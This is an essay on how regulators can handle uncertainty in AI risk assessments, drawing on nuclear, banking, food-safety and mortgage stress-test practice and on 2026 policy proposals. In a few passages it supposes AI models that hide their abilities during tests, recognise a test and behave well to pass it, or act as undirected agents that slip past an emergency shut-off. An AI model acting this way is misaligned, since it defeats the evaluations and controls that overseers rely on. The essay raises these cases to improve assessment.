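A reactor assessment contains many modelling choices, most of which do not affect a given decision. Stage E is a search for the model uncertainties that Drouin and colleagues call "key", meaning those that could push the result past the acceptance guideline.

The operator first goes through the assessment step by step and lists every point where the analysts chose between reasonable approaches. In one case from the NRC's course, two computer programs predict how a reactor core melts. Both match the available data well, but they make different assumptions, such as whether solid debris can block a channel, so they can predict different temperatures and amounts of hydrogen. For each choice, the operator records which part of the assessment it affects, what the analysts assumed, how another choice would change the assessment,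 and whether the assumption leans towards caution. Too much caution can also do harm, because exaggerating one risk can hide a real one elsewhere.

The operator then removes choices that are irrelevant to the request and those where the analysts used a consensus model. It also adds any new uncertainties the change creates.

The operator then runs a quick test on the remaining assumptions. They take an event whose probability is in doubt, such as a pump failure, set that probability to 1 and recalculate. If the result stays within the guideline, no dispute about the event's probability can change the decision. In an example from Drouin and colleagues, the estimated frequency of core damage is 3 in 100,000 years and the guideline allows 5 in 100,000 years. The estimate can therefore rise by a factor of at most 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.7, and any event that would raise it by more than that if it were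 certain needs a closer look.

The closer look is more realistic. The operator finds the probability at which the result would just cross the guideline, then asks whether any credible hypothesis supports a value that high. This is a reverse stress test of a single assumption. Analysts often multiply an input by 2, 5 or 10 instead. Drouin and colleagues accept this only if the analysts can justify the factor from an understanding of the problem.

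In the cyberattack example, the largest acceptable increase in the result is a factor of 10. Three of the inputs are the chances that attackers get into the network, that they spread, and that a successful attack costs over $1 billion. Raising any one of these to 100% multiplies the result by exactly 10, which just reaches the tolerance. Raising the chance of a shutdown to 100% multiplies the result by 100, so this input needs a closer look. The result reaches the tolerance when the chance of a shutdown is 10%. The developer's 200 simulated attempts gave a range that stopped at 3.6%, so the developer could argue that 10% is not credible.

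A developer that stopped there would conclude that none of these inputs was a key uncertainty. But Drouin and colleagues also require operators to test uncertainties in groups, because their combined effect can be greater than the sum of their separate effects. Their example is a plant that has lost its outside power supply. Its emergency diesel generators often need battery power to start, and how long the batteries last depends on whether staff switch off unnecessary equipment in time. If the batteries run out before the generators are running again, nobody can restart them. An analyst who tested the generators, the batteries and the staff separately would miss these dependencies.

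When several probabilities share a source of doubt, the operator sets them all to 1 together. In the cyberattack example, assuming that attackers always get through the first two steps raises the result to 1 in 100, ten times the tolerance. The developer then has to consider realistic links between the steps, such as the chances of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1 in the stress test above. Its 200 simulated attempts can't rule those out, because they measured the last step separately from the first two. If most of the simulated attackers were too unskilled to reach that step in a real attack, a 1% success rate overall would be compatible with a 10% rate among those who do reach it.

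Doubts about structure take more work to test, because the operator has to change the assessment's diagrams of how accidents unfold and sometimes add new kinds of accident. The analysts must also be able to propose credible alternatives. Drouin and colleagues count an alternative as credible if it has a sound technical basis and comes from people with relevant knowledge and experience. This standard works better for pumps than for AI agents, where experts disagree and the relevant experience is only a few years old. Applied strictly, it could exclude the possibilities that most need testing.

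Stage E can also guide monitoring. When operators relax the special maintenance rules for less important equipment, no accepted model predicts how much less reliable the equipment will become. They therefore assume that its reliability worsens by some factor, show that the extra risk would be small, and later check that the real decline stays within that factor. The AI developer could do the same with attempted attacks. Its estimated risk stays within the tolerance at up to 100 attempts a year, so it could promise to report the number of attempts and to restrict access well before that number reaches 100. This promise is useful only if somebody can count the attempts and the steps really are independent. If the steps are linked as in the stress test, the limit would be two attempts a year.

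### The smallest changes that reach the tolerance

A full reverse stress test applies this backward reasoning to every assumption, including those that are not model inputs. Each row below changes one part of the cyberattack risk model and keeps the rest the same.

| Assumption | Developer's value | Value that gives 1 in 1,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10 | 100 |
| Chance of getting in | 0.1 | 1 |
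| Chance of spreading | 0.1 | 1 |
| Chance of a shutdown | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Chance that a success costs over $1 billion | 0.1 | 1 |
| Link between steps | None | Success at each step makes success at the next about 3.2 times as likely |
| Extra attempts by a highly skilled team | None | One every 11 years |
| Risk from missing pathways | None | 9 in 10,000 a year |

The skilled team from the earlier example succeeds one time in ten, so just one extra attempt every 11 years would use up the whole margin between the developer's estimate and the tolerance.

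Each of the five numerical inputs would have to rise tenfold to change the decision, and for three of them that would mean a probability of 1. Much smaller changes to the assumptions in the last three rows would be enough. Those assumptions concern the model's structure and omissions, for which the developer has the least evidence, so more data about the five inputs would do little to protect the decision.

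The sizes of the changes can't be compared directly, however. A tenfold rise in attempts could come from a clerical error, so it might be more likely than a 3.2-fold link between steps, even though it's a larger change. Reviewers have to judge how plausible each change is from evidence outside the risk model.

Changing one assumption at a time also makes a risk model look more robust than it is. If the true values of all five inputs were just under 60% higher than estimated, the result would reach the tolerance, because 1.585 to the fifth power is about 10. The inputs could easily all be too low if, for example, they came from records that predate attackers' wide use of AI.

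### How Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed their stress tests

Two American mortgage companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, passed a regulator's stress test for six years and then collapsed. By mid-2008, they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of home loans. Their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), spent almost a decade developing the test, which took effect in 2002. Every quarter, the test calculated whether each company had enough capital to survive ten years of bad house prices and extreme interest rates. The economist Joseph Stiglitz and two co-authors concluded that a company that met the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency.

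Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters. In September 2008 the government declared them insolvent and took control, and the US Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion.

Frame, Gerardi and Willen, in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), rebuilt the part of the test covering 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about 75% of the companies' business. They compared three versions of the model that predicted defaults. The first was OFHEO's own, which used data on loans from 1979 to 1997 and was never re-estimated by OFHEO. The second had the same structure, but they re-estimated it every quarter from the previous seven years of data. The third also used borrowers' credit scores, missing paperwork, local unemployment and county house prices.

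They first gave every version the true path of house prices and interest rates, so any error had to come from the model, not the scenario. At the end of 2007, OFHEO's version predicted that about 0.5% of loans would default over two years, but about 2% did. Re-estimating the model roughly halved the errors after 2006. Borrowers' behaviour had changed. In data from before 2000, a loan for more than 90% of a home's value was about four times as likely to default as a loan for less than 60%, but in data from 2001 to 2008 it was 16 times as likely.

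Frame and colleagues then ran the ten-year stress test with each version. The legal minimum capital for this kind of risk was 0.45% of the loans, so the test gave a warning only when predicted losses exceeded that amount.

| Version of the model | Predicted loss in late 2008, OFHEO's house prices | First warning with OFHEO's house prices | First warning with the house prices that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
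| OFHEO's original | 0.51% | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated every quarter | 1.7% | Fourth quarter of 2007 | Almost a year earlier |
| Re-estimated, with extra information | 3.7% | Near the end of 2007 | By the third quarter of 2006 |

OFHEO's original version gave its first warning in the same quarter that the companies failed. Fixing either the outdated model or the mild scenario would have produced the warning about three quarters earlier, and fixing both would have produced it two years earlier. The comparison benefits somewhat from hindsight, since nobody in 2006 knew what house prices would do. The third version's one-quarter-ahead forecasts also predicted more defaults than occurred between 2008 and 2010.

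OFHEO's scenario had house prices falling by 11% from their peak, but actual prices fell by 18%. Frame and colleagues do not treat that gap as a fault in itself. A regulator could choose a scenario so extreme that the companies could never fail, but the cost might exceed the benefit. They do criticise the scenario's timing, because it had prices rising by 2% over the first ten quarters, just when new loans are at growing risk of default.

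The test also counted only loans that the companies already held. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so earlier tests could not include them. Even the best version with the true house prices implied that the companies could have survived with no capital if the same crash had come two years earlier, which Frame and colleagues find implausible. Policymakers had considered including future loans in the 1990s, but decided that the benefit did not justify having to guess their number and quality.

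OFHEO had reasons not to change the model. The law required it to publish the test in enough detail for anyone to repeat it, which made changes cumbersome. The agency also depended on Congress for its yearly budget, and the companies it regulated had powerful allies there.

An AI stress test could repeat each of these mistakes. Testing only the AI model now on sale is like counting only existing loans, because a stronger version may come out within months. The top score on Cybench, for example, rose by about half between October and the end of 2025. An assessment meant to hold for a year should therefore include the AI models the developer expects to release in that time, even though their abilities are partly guesswork.

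### What a pass leaves open

OFHEO ran severe conditions through a faulty model, and the same thing can happen in the cyberattack example. Suppose the regulator asks what would happen if attempts tripled to 30 a year. The developer's risk model gives 3 in 10,000, well within the tolerance. But if the skilled-team case is true, the real figure is 3 in 100, and the AI model was already ten times over the tolerance before attempts tripled. A stress test can reveal errors in a risk model's structure only if someone changes that structure or runs the same conditions through a second risk model built by a different team.

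A stress test also doesn't show how likely its scenario is. The test with linked steps shows only that the AI model would exceed the tolerance if the chances were 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1. To use the result in a decision, the regulator has to judge for itself how likely that case is. If the only two possibilities are the developer's 1 in 10,000 and the stressed 5 in 1,000, the overall probability stays within the tolerance as long as the linked case has less than about an 18% chance of being true. The regulator would in effect be treating the linked case as certain if it rejected the AI model because of the stress test alone, or as impossible if it ignored the result.

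Stress tests also can't cover scenarios that nobody has imagined. A long list of passed tests can make people overconfident, because every variation on a familiar attack adds to the list. Reviewers can reduce this problem by having outsiders choose some of the scenarios, and by starting from the harm and asking what else could cause it.

### Searching many futures for the ones where a policy fails

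*Robust decision making* takes the search much further. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed it for long-term policy problems where experts cannot agree on a risk model or on probabilities. Planners have used it for water supplies, where a decision about reservoirs may have to work for decades under an unknown climate.

The analysts start with a proposed policy and a goal. They run a computer model under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, each of which they call a future, and mark those in which the policy misses the goal. They then use a statistical program to look for a short description of what the failures have in common, such as "demand grows quickly and rainfall drops by a tenth". The analysts use that description to improve the policy and repeat the process. They look for a policy that does acceptably well across a wide range of futures, even if another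 would do better in the most likely one.

In a small version for the cyberattack example, the policy is to release the AI model with its present safeguards, and the goal is to stay within the tolerance. The analysts vary the number of attempts and the strength of the link between steps, which gives 16 futures. The table shows each future's yearly probability of harm per 1,000, and the policy fails wherever the figure is above 1.

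| Attempts per year | Steps independent | Each success doubles the next chance | Each success triples it | Each success multiplies it by five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 5 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 25 |

The policy fails in nine of the 16 futures. It passes even at 100 attempts a year if the steps are independent, but fails at 10 if they are strongly linked. The link therefore matters more than the number of attempts, and the developer would learn more from the full-length exercises in its assumption register than from a better count of attackers.

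The analysts could then test a second policy, under which the developer checks customers' identities and so prevents 80% of attempts. Every figure in the table falls by the same proportion, and the policy fails in only three futures, all with at least 50 attempts before the checks and a strong link between steps. Whether that is good enough depends on how plausible those three futures are and how much the checks burden legitimate users.

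The count of 9 failures out of 16 depends on which rows and columns the analysts chose, so it does not mean a 56% chance of failure. A finer grid at the top left would have produced a lower share. The method also relies on a computer model, so like a stress test it can miss a pathway. For example, no future in the table contains an AI agent that attacks without anyone directing it. The analysts could add such futures by including a range of values for the extra risk, and they would find that both policies fail once it reaches 1 in 1,000, however few attempts people make.

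Some AI risk studies already use parts of these methods. The SaferAI cyber report and the survey of biosecurity experts are both scenario analyses, because they re-estimate the risk for more capable AI while holding most other things constant.

The Bayesian network that Jackson, Raman and colleagues proposed for cyber threats comes closer to a reverse stress test, because an analyst can work back from an intolerable outcome to its most likely causes. Which causes appear most likely depends on the probabilities already in the network, which are part of the risk model under test. A reviewer who doubts those probabilities would also want the smallest changes that reach the same outcome, because they can be found without trusting the probabilities.

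## Whether regulators should ask for a number, and what to decide with it

A stress test can show that the AI model in the cyberattack example would exceed the tolerance if the steps of an attack were linked. The regulator still has to judge how likely that is and decide whether to allow the release. Regulators and researchers disagree about whether to express that judgement as a number. Some want every assessment to include a probability that its risk model is inadequate. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on risks in food, asks its scientists for one overall judgement that covers as many doubts as possible. American bank regulators rely on independent experts to challenge risk models and do not ask for a probability of error. Others argue that probabilities mean little when nobody can list what might go wrong.

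### Asking for the chance of inadequacy

The main reason to ask for a number is that the decision implies one anyway. If an inadequate risk model means a 2% yearly chance of harm, the AI model in the example meets the tolerance only when the chance that the risk model is inadequate is below about 4.5%. A regulator who approves the release because the risk is tolerable is acting as if the chance were that low, even if nobody has written it down. Writing the number down lets other people challenge it and makes it easier to notice when regulators treat two similar companies differently.

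But approval implies only an upper limit, so a regulator could approve without choosing between 1% and 4%. The limit also depends on accepting the tolerance and the 2%. A regulator who approved the AI model for its benefits, despite the risk, would imply nothing about the risk model. The argument therefore supports asking reviewers whether they think the chance is above or below the limit, and how sure they are, but not asking them for a figure such as 3.7%.

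Publishing a single figure could mislead people about the quality of the evidence. The two reviewers who chose different reference classes for the cyberattack risk model got 1% and 10%. If the regulator published only the average, 5.5%, readers would not learn that the reviewers disagreed. A range would show them that the AI model passes at one end and fails at the other, so the evidence does not settle whether it passes. A verbal summary such as "some doubt remains" would also hide the disagreement, because both reviewers could agree to it.

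Manipulation is a more serious worry, because a company that has to state its own chance of inadequacy has an obvious reason to state a low one. In the example, changing 10% to 4% turns a refusal into an approval, and nobody could prove that 4% was dishonest. Companies can also choose convenient words and tolerances, so this is not a reason to prefer words to numbers. Under the EU's Code, companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that they have to do so in advance, which stops them from loosening the criteria just before a release. A regulator could likewise fix the definition and reference class for the chance of inadequacy before anyone sees the company's estimate. Having somebody other than the company supply the figure would be safer still.

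Numbers make assessments easier to compare only if every company estimates the same thing. If one company calls its risk model adequate when the true probability is at most 5 in 10,000, and another allows 1 in 1,000, their estimates of the chance that their models are inadequate are not directly comparable. Tests and reports have the same problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, warns that the blueprint's comparable reports, severe-risk evaluations and outside audits all rely on methods that do not exist yet. Using the same reviewers for every company would help, because even if they were too optimistic about all the risk models and their figures were too low, they could still correctly identify the weakest model.

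### One overall judgement in food safety

EFSA has required numbers for years in a field with plenty of disagreement. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) sets out the approach. Assessors list the sources of uncertainty in each part of an assessment, judge the combined effect of as many as they can, and express it as a range of possible answers with probabilities. They do not have to quantify each source separately, which Benford and colleagues consider neither necessary nor possible. If they can't include a source in the combined judgement, they describe it in words next to the result.

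Benford and colleagues give three reasons for preferring numbers. People interpret words such as "unlikely" differently. Words also tend to carry value judgements that scientists have no mandate to make. For example, "negligible" suggests that a risk is acceptable. And many decisions compare two quantities, such as how much of a substance people eat and how much is harmful. Every EFSA panel tried the draft rules on at least one assessment during a trial year. Some staff objected to putting numbers on uncertainty, often because the numbers depend on expert judgement, but EFSA's Scientific Committee kept the requirement. The trial showed that scientists in many fields can work this way, but not that their probabilities were accurate.

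Suppose a panel of this kind reads the developer's assessment and assumption register in the cyberattack example. The panel gives an 85% chance that the true yearly probability is about 1 in 10,000, a 10% chance that it is about 1 in 1,000 and a 5% chance that it is about 1 in 100. The weighted average is about 7 in 10,000, so the AI model passes. The panel did not have to sort risk models into adequate and inadequate, which avoids one of the objections to the formula.

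But suppose the panel could not put a probability on attacks by AI agents that nobody directs, and said so in words. The figure of 7 in 10,000 is then correct only if such attacks add nothing. The gap between that figure and the tolerance is about 3 in 10,000. The regulator had earlier given such attacks a 2% chance of being a real pathway and a 6% yearly probability of harm if they were, which adds 12 in 10,000, or about four times the gap. The panel's statement that it could not estimate this risk would therefore matter more to the decision than the 7 in 10,000.

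According to Benford and colleagues, when assessors leave something out of the numbers, the result is conditional on what they assumed about it, and they must make clear that they do not know how likely other conditions are. Benford and colleagues also accept that nobody can include unknown unknowns. Ord and colleagues try to include them with a formula that reserves some probability for faults nobody has identified. EFSA's figure is easier to defend because the panel can point to the evidence behind each part of it, but the figure covers less of the risk.

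### Validation without a probability in banking

American banks use risk models to price loans and to decide how much capital they need. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced SR 11-7, the guidance that banks had used since 2011, with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). Banks that follow the new guidance examine a model's design and assumptions, compare its output with what later happens, and keep monitoring it as products and markets change, but they do not estimate the probability that the model is wrong.

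The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which means criticism by experts who know the subject, are independent enough to be objective and have enough influence to get changes made. A reviewer who finds a specific fault gives the bank something to fix, even if reviewers would disagree about the probability of error. The bank and the reviewer also have no single figure to negotiate over. The agencies recommend looking at risk models together as well as one by one, because several may depend on the same data or assumptions and fail at the same time.

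This approach works best where outcomes are common. A bank sees many loans default every year and can compare them with its predictions. The agencies regard that comparison as particularly useful for risk models that depend heavily on expert judgement. AI risk models depend on expert judgement more than most, but nobody has a record of billion-dollar AI attacks to compare with the experts' estimates. A regulator could check the estimates for the early steps of an attack this way, but would have to judge the rest by argument. The agencies acknowledge that a serious risk of error can remain after rigorous validation, and for AI most of the risk could remain.

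SR 26-2 is also not binding. The agencies will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, though they can still act if poor management of risk models leads to unsafe or illegal practices. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI because these are new and changing quickly. It also excludes simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets, so the developer's five-input multiplication in the cyberattack example would probably not count as a model.

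An AI regulator who borrowed the approach would have to drop both exclusions. A simple multiplication may be all that supports a major release, and the SaferAI cyber study used a generative AI model in place of experts for eight of its nine scenarios. The regulator would still need a rule for turning criticism into a decision. A reviewer who passes a risk model implies that the remaining doubt is small enough, but without a number nobody can tell whether two reviewers mean the same thing by "small enough".

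### Harms that nobody can list

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) raises a deeper objection to probabilities. When regulators assess a new drug, they know roughly which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and mainly need to find out how often they happen. With advanced AI, nobody can list all the harms in advance. In the standard theory the paper cites, probabilities belong to events that people can describe and tell apart. On this view, if people cannot describe the possible outcomes, probabilistic reasoning "loses much of its meaning".

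They are right that adding up scenarios cannot give the total probability of harm if some scenarios are missing. But the regulator in the cyberattack example is asking about a single event, an attack with the AI model's help that causes more than $1 billion in damage within a year. The standard theory requires only that people can describe the event happening and not happening, which they can do without listing every way it could happen. In the same way, an insurer can give the probability that a house will burn down without listing every possible cause of a fire.

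The insurer has records of past fires, while the AI regulator has almost no evidence about missing pathways, which makes the regulator's probability unreliable, though not meaningless. The objection is stronger for harms that nobody has defined, such as damage to society that no one has thought to measure, because there is then no event to assign a probability to. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that they use a version of probability theory that some theorists, including Bruno de Finetti, do not accept.

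They also don't want to give up numbers. They propose a procedure based on the US government's terrorism insurance programme, which gave insurers a detailed story about an invented attack and required them to estimate their losses. In the story, a car bomb in Atlanta spreads radioactive caesium over several neighbourhoods, and the details include the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. For AI, an agency would write similar stories about possible catastrophes. Insurance underwriters, whose job is to price risks, would estimate how likely each catastrophe was and how much it would cost. The writers and the underwriters would work independently. The agency would publish the results and then write another story, so that over time the stories covered more of the harms that nobody had previously imagined.

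The estimates would need care, because a detailed story is always less likely than the general kind of event it illustrates. The chance of a bomb at that corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023 was close to zero, even if the chance of a similar bomb somewhere in the United States was not. Underwriters would have to price the general kind of event, or the total would be far too low. The insurers in the terrorism exercise also mainly estimated losses, which may be easier to judge than probabilities. The procedure seems most useful for finding missing pathways. Once someone has written a convincing story about AI agents attacking on their own, a regulator can at least ask for a probability and a test.

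### What a safety margin does not cover

A regulator who distrusts all these figures might demand a large safety margin. The EU's Code, published by the European Commission, requires a margin but doesn't set its size. The margin has to allow for the possibility that the AI model becomes more capable after the assessment, that the assessment is inaccurate, or that people get around the safeguards. The company also has to describe its margins in a report to the AI Office and list the foreseeable conditions under which its case for release would fail. It has to update the report if one of those conditions occurs.

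The simplest margin is a required gap between the conditional estimate and the tolerance. In the cyberattack example, the estimate is already a tenth of the tolerance. The table shows the effect of a larger gap if the risk model still has a 10% chance of being inadequate and the yearly chance of harm is still 2% when it is.

| Developer's estimate (per year) | Times below the tolerance | Yearly probability of harm, allowing for inadequacy |
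|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 2.09 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 2.01 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 2.00 in 1,000 |
| Zero | No limit | 2.00 in 1,000 |

No margin of this kind brings the AI model within the tolerance, because its possible inadequacy alone contributes 0.002, twice what the regulator accepts. A strict margin could even do harm by encouraging the developer to refine the five inputs instead of looking for missing pathways.

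A gap protects against errors that make the whole calculation too low by some factor, but not against a pathway that the calculation left out.

Under the Code, companies define levels of risk mainly by what an AI model can do. A company could therefore set a safety margin based on abilities, for example by adding safeguards when its AI model reaches three-quarters of the test score it considers dangerous. This margin may also reduce the risk from a faulty risk model, because a less capable AI model is usually less useful to attackers by any route, including routes nobody has listed. The margin fails if the AI model hides its abilities during the test, or if the harm depends on an ability the test does not measure.

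### Refusing, testing, limiting and adding safeguards

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk from AI depends on how companies build it and how societies govern it. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. The same is true in the cyberattack example, where the regulator has more choices than yes and no, and each changes the probability of harm differently.

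The total of 2.09 in 1,000 has three parts. The developer's own estimate contributes 0.09, the possibility that the steps are linked contributes 0.80, and the possibility that AI agents attack without direction contributes 1.20. The next table uses invented effects to show how some measures would change each part.

| Decision | Developer's estimate | Linked steps | Undirected AI agents | Total per 1,000 a year |
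|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve as proposed | 0.09 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 2.09 |
| Check customers' identities, which prevents 80% of attempts by people | 0.02 | 0.16 | 1.20 | 1.38 |
| Remove the tools for acting on outside systems, which prevents 80% of attacks by AI agents | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 1.13 |
| Do both | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Add an emergency shut-off that stops three attacks in four before they cost $1 billion | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.52 |

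**Refusal** removes nearly all of this risk, although someone could still steal an unreleased AI model. It also removes the benefits, and may achieve little if another company already offers something similar. It makes most sense when no affordable measure brings the total within the tolerance.

**Demanding a test** makes sense only if some possible result would change the decision. The 200 full-length exercises in the assumption register would probably reveal any linked steps, but they could not lead to approval on their own. If they produced no complete success, the total would fall to about 1.5 in 1,000, which is still too high, and any success would strengthen the case for refusal. A test for undirected attacks could not lead to approval on its own either, because even if it would catch the problem three times out of four, a clean result would leave the total at about 1.2 in 1,000. Clean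 results on both would lower the total to about 0.5 in 1,000, so the regulator should ask for both tests or neither. However, an AI model that recognised the test for undirected attacks could pass it by behaving well, and the 0.5 in 1,000 figure would then be too low.

**Limits** work only on the pathways they address. Checking identities does nothing about AI agents that act on their own, and removing tools does little about human attackers, so each limit on its own leaves the total above the tolerance. Limits also need monitoring that gives a warning before the harm occurs. For example, the regulator could approve the release on condition that the developer restricts access as soon as it learns that attackers have reached a company's most important systems, since this should rarely happen if the steps are independent. The bank regulators allow something similar when a bank urgently needs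 a risk model before it is fully validated. The bank can tell users about the gaps, limit the model's use and monitor it more closely.

Independent evaluators can help with the monitoring. Under the Code, companies give them free access to the AI model after release, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. A company can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days.

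**A safeguard that does not depend on the risk model** reduces all three parts. The emergency shut-off in the table would bring the total within the tolerance if it stopped slightly more than half of the attacks, and no one would have to know which fault is real. That success rate is easier to support than a claim that the chance of inadequacy is below 4.5%, because the developer can run drills and measure how quickly the shut-off cuts off access.

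An AI agent that can attack without human direction might also be able to avoid the shut-off. If the shut-off worked on human attackers but never on AI agents, the total would be 1.4 in 1,000 and the AI model would fail. The regulator should therefore look for a safeguard that would still work in the case that worries it most. Offline backups at the companies that attackers target are one candidate, because they limit the damage whether a person or an AI agent carries out the attack.

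### Who should make the judgement

At EFSA, scientists describe how uncertain they are, and the officials they advise decide what to do about it. Benford and colleagues treat this division as a general principle. For AI, technical reviewers would estimate the chance that the model is inadequate, and officials who answer to the public would decide how large a chance to tolerate and choose among the options above. If the same people did both, they could skew the estimate to get the decision they preferred.

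The developer knows its AI model best but profits from approval, so its staff may lack independence. Outsiders may lack access or influence. Several American proposals from 2026 would require outside assessment to address this.

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which members of both parties introduced in July. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an "independent verification organization" to judge whether their framework, monitoring and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the verifier could see unredacted documents at any time and would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the government.

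Smaller companies covered by the bill would need only a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. A company could pass that audit with a bad risk model if it had promised to use that model and did. A verifier that has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough would find it much harder to avoid asking whether the risk model is adequate.

Under the bill, an AI model's catastrophic risk would be "acceptable" if the model's benefits outweigh it, considering the probability and size of both, even if the risk exceeds a tolerance. Verifiers could hardly judge this without at least rough probabilities, though the definition does not require them to state any. In the cyberattack example, a 2.09 in 1,000 chance of a $1 billion loss averages about $2 million a year. A product that earns billions would easily outweigh that, so an AI model with twice the tolerable risk could pass.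 The comparison would be closer if an attack could cost far more than $1 billion, or if the verifier gave extra weight to disasters.

Verifiers would need a government licence. To get one, they would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and disclose their funding. They could lose it if an AI model they had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe, unless they had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give them a reason to be careful, but disasters are too rare to reveal many mistakes. If a verifier wrongly approved ten AI models, each with a 2 in 1,000 yearly risk of causing a disaster, there would be one disaster every 50 years on average. The government would therefore have to find most of the verifiers' errors by checking their work.

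Another difficulty is who pays the assessor. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that an assessor funded by the industry raises immediate concerns about incentives and conflicts of interest. A government body avoids this problem but needs money and skilled staff. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which argues for compulsory vetting before release, says the $15 million budget of the federal centre that tests AI models is too small for systematic work. The Code's definition of "independent external" rules out any financial dependence on the company, so an auditor that got most of its income from one developer would probably not meet it.

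Independent assessors also need sound methods. The Center for Democracy and Technology expects outside assessment to reduce conflicts of interest, but notes in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it is still hard to build tests that measure what assessors intend. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), it warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. That could happen if a company used a favourable report on a weak risk model as a defence after a disaster.

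Some states have moved faster than Congress. Illinois now requires yearly independent audits of the most advanced developers, and California is setting up standards and a register for AI auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The Massachusetts Senate has passed a requirement for independent catastrophic-risk testing. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that the House has not agreed to it and that it will lapse on 5 January 2027 unless both chambers agree.

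The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding new duties of this kind. OpenAI supports the bill (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*), while some in the industry had called the audits in an earlier draft too aggressive (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). The bill is still in committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that to improve the prospects for AI legislation.

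### Uncertainty as an argument for and against regulation

People draw opposite conclusions from the same lack of evidence. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, argues that rules based on risk management cannot prevent harms that nobody can foresee. In Howell's view, some harm is inevitable while society learns about a new technology, so governments should write rules for particular uses and focus on remedying harm afterwards, for example through insurance.

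Insurance does not remove the need for an estimate, because the insurer has to set a price. An insurer that charged $1 million a year to cover a $1 billion loss would lose money on average if the yearly risk were above 1 in 1,000. The insurer has a better reason than the developer to get the estimate right, since it pays for mistakes. But money cannot make up for thousands of deaths, and a large enough disaster could bankrupt both the developer and the insurer.

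Tokson (2024) argues in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that governments have long acted on risks they could not calculate precisely, such as pandemics and climate change. Tokson is arguing against the computer scientists who write the newsletter *AI Snake Oil*, who had said that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI have no sound basis and should not guide policy. Where a technology creates a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe, Tokson favours a "maximin" rule, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad.

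The rule still depends partly on probability, because somebody has to judge which risks are likely enough to count as nontrivial. Without that threshold, the rule would forbid almost anything that could conceivably end in disaster. It also gives no clear answer when both choices have a terrible worst case, as they might if defenders needed the AI model to stop attacks by others.

Tokson also suggests estimating the risk of extinction by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that lead to it, such as the development of extremely capable AI and a failure to align it with human goals. This repeats the developer's mistake in the cyberattack example unless each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

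Tokson makes the narrower and more convincing claim that uncertainty alone does not rule out regulation, though regulation can still be wrong if its costs are too high. By the same reasoning, uncertainty alone does not justify a particular rule. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), AI changes so fast that governments may lock in bad policies if they act early, and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. California's law is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies disclose evidence that governments can check and use in later rules.

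Until there is better evidence, many decisions will depend on who has the burden of proof. In the example, the chance of inadequacy is somewhere between 1% and 10%, so nobody can show convincingly whether the AI model is within the tolerance. The release is therefore blocked if the developer has to show that the model is within the tolerance, but goes ahead if the regulator has to show that it is not.

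Existing rules and proposals differ on whether the company or the government must justify its decision. Under the EU's Code, a company releases an AI model only after finding the risks acceptable, and must justify that finding to the AI Office. Recital 7 of the Code also supports caution where the data do not yet allow a complete assessment. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could suspend an AI model that posed a present or impending catastrophic risk, but would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. A possible fault in a risk model would rarely be enough to justify such an order. Amodei has called for a federal power to block dangerous releases. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that his proposal would bring new accusations that Anthropic wants strict rules to protect its own lead.

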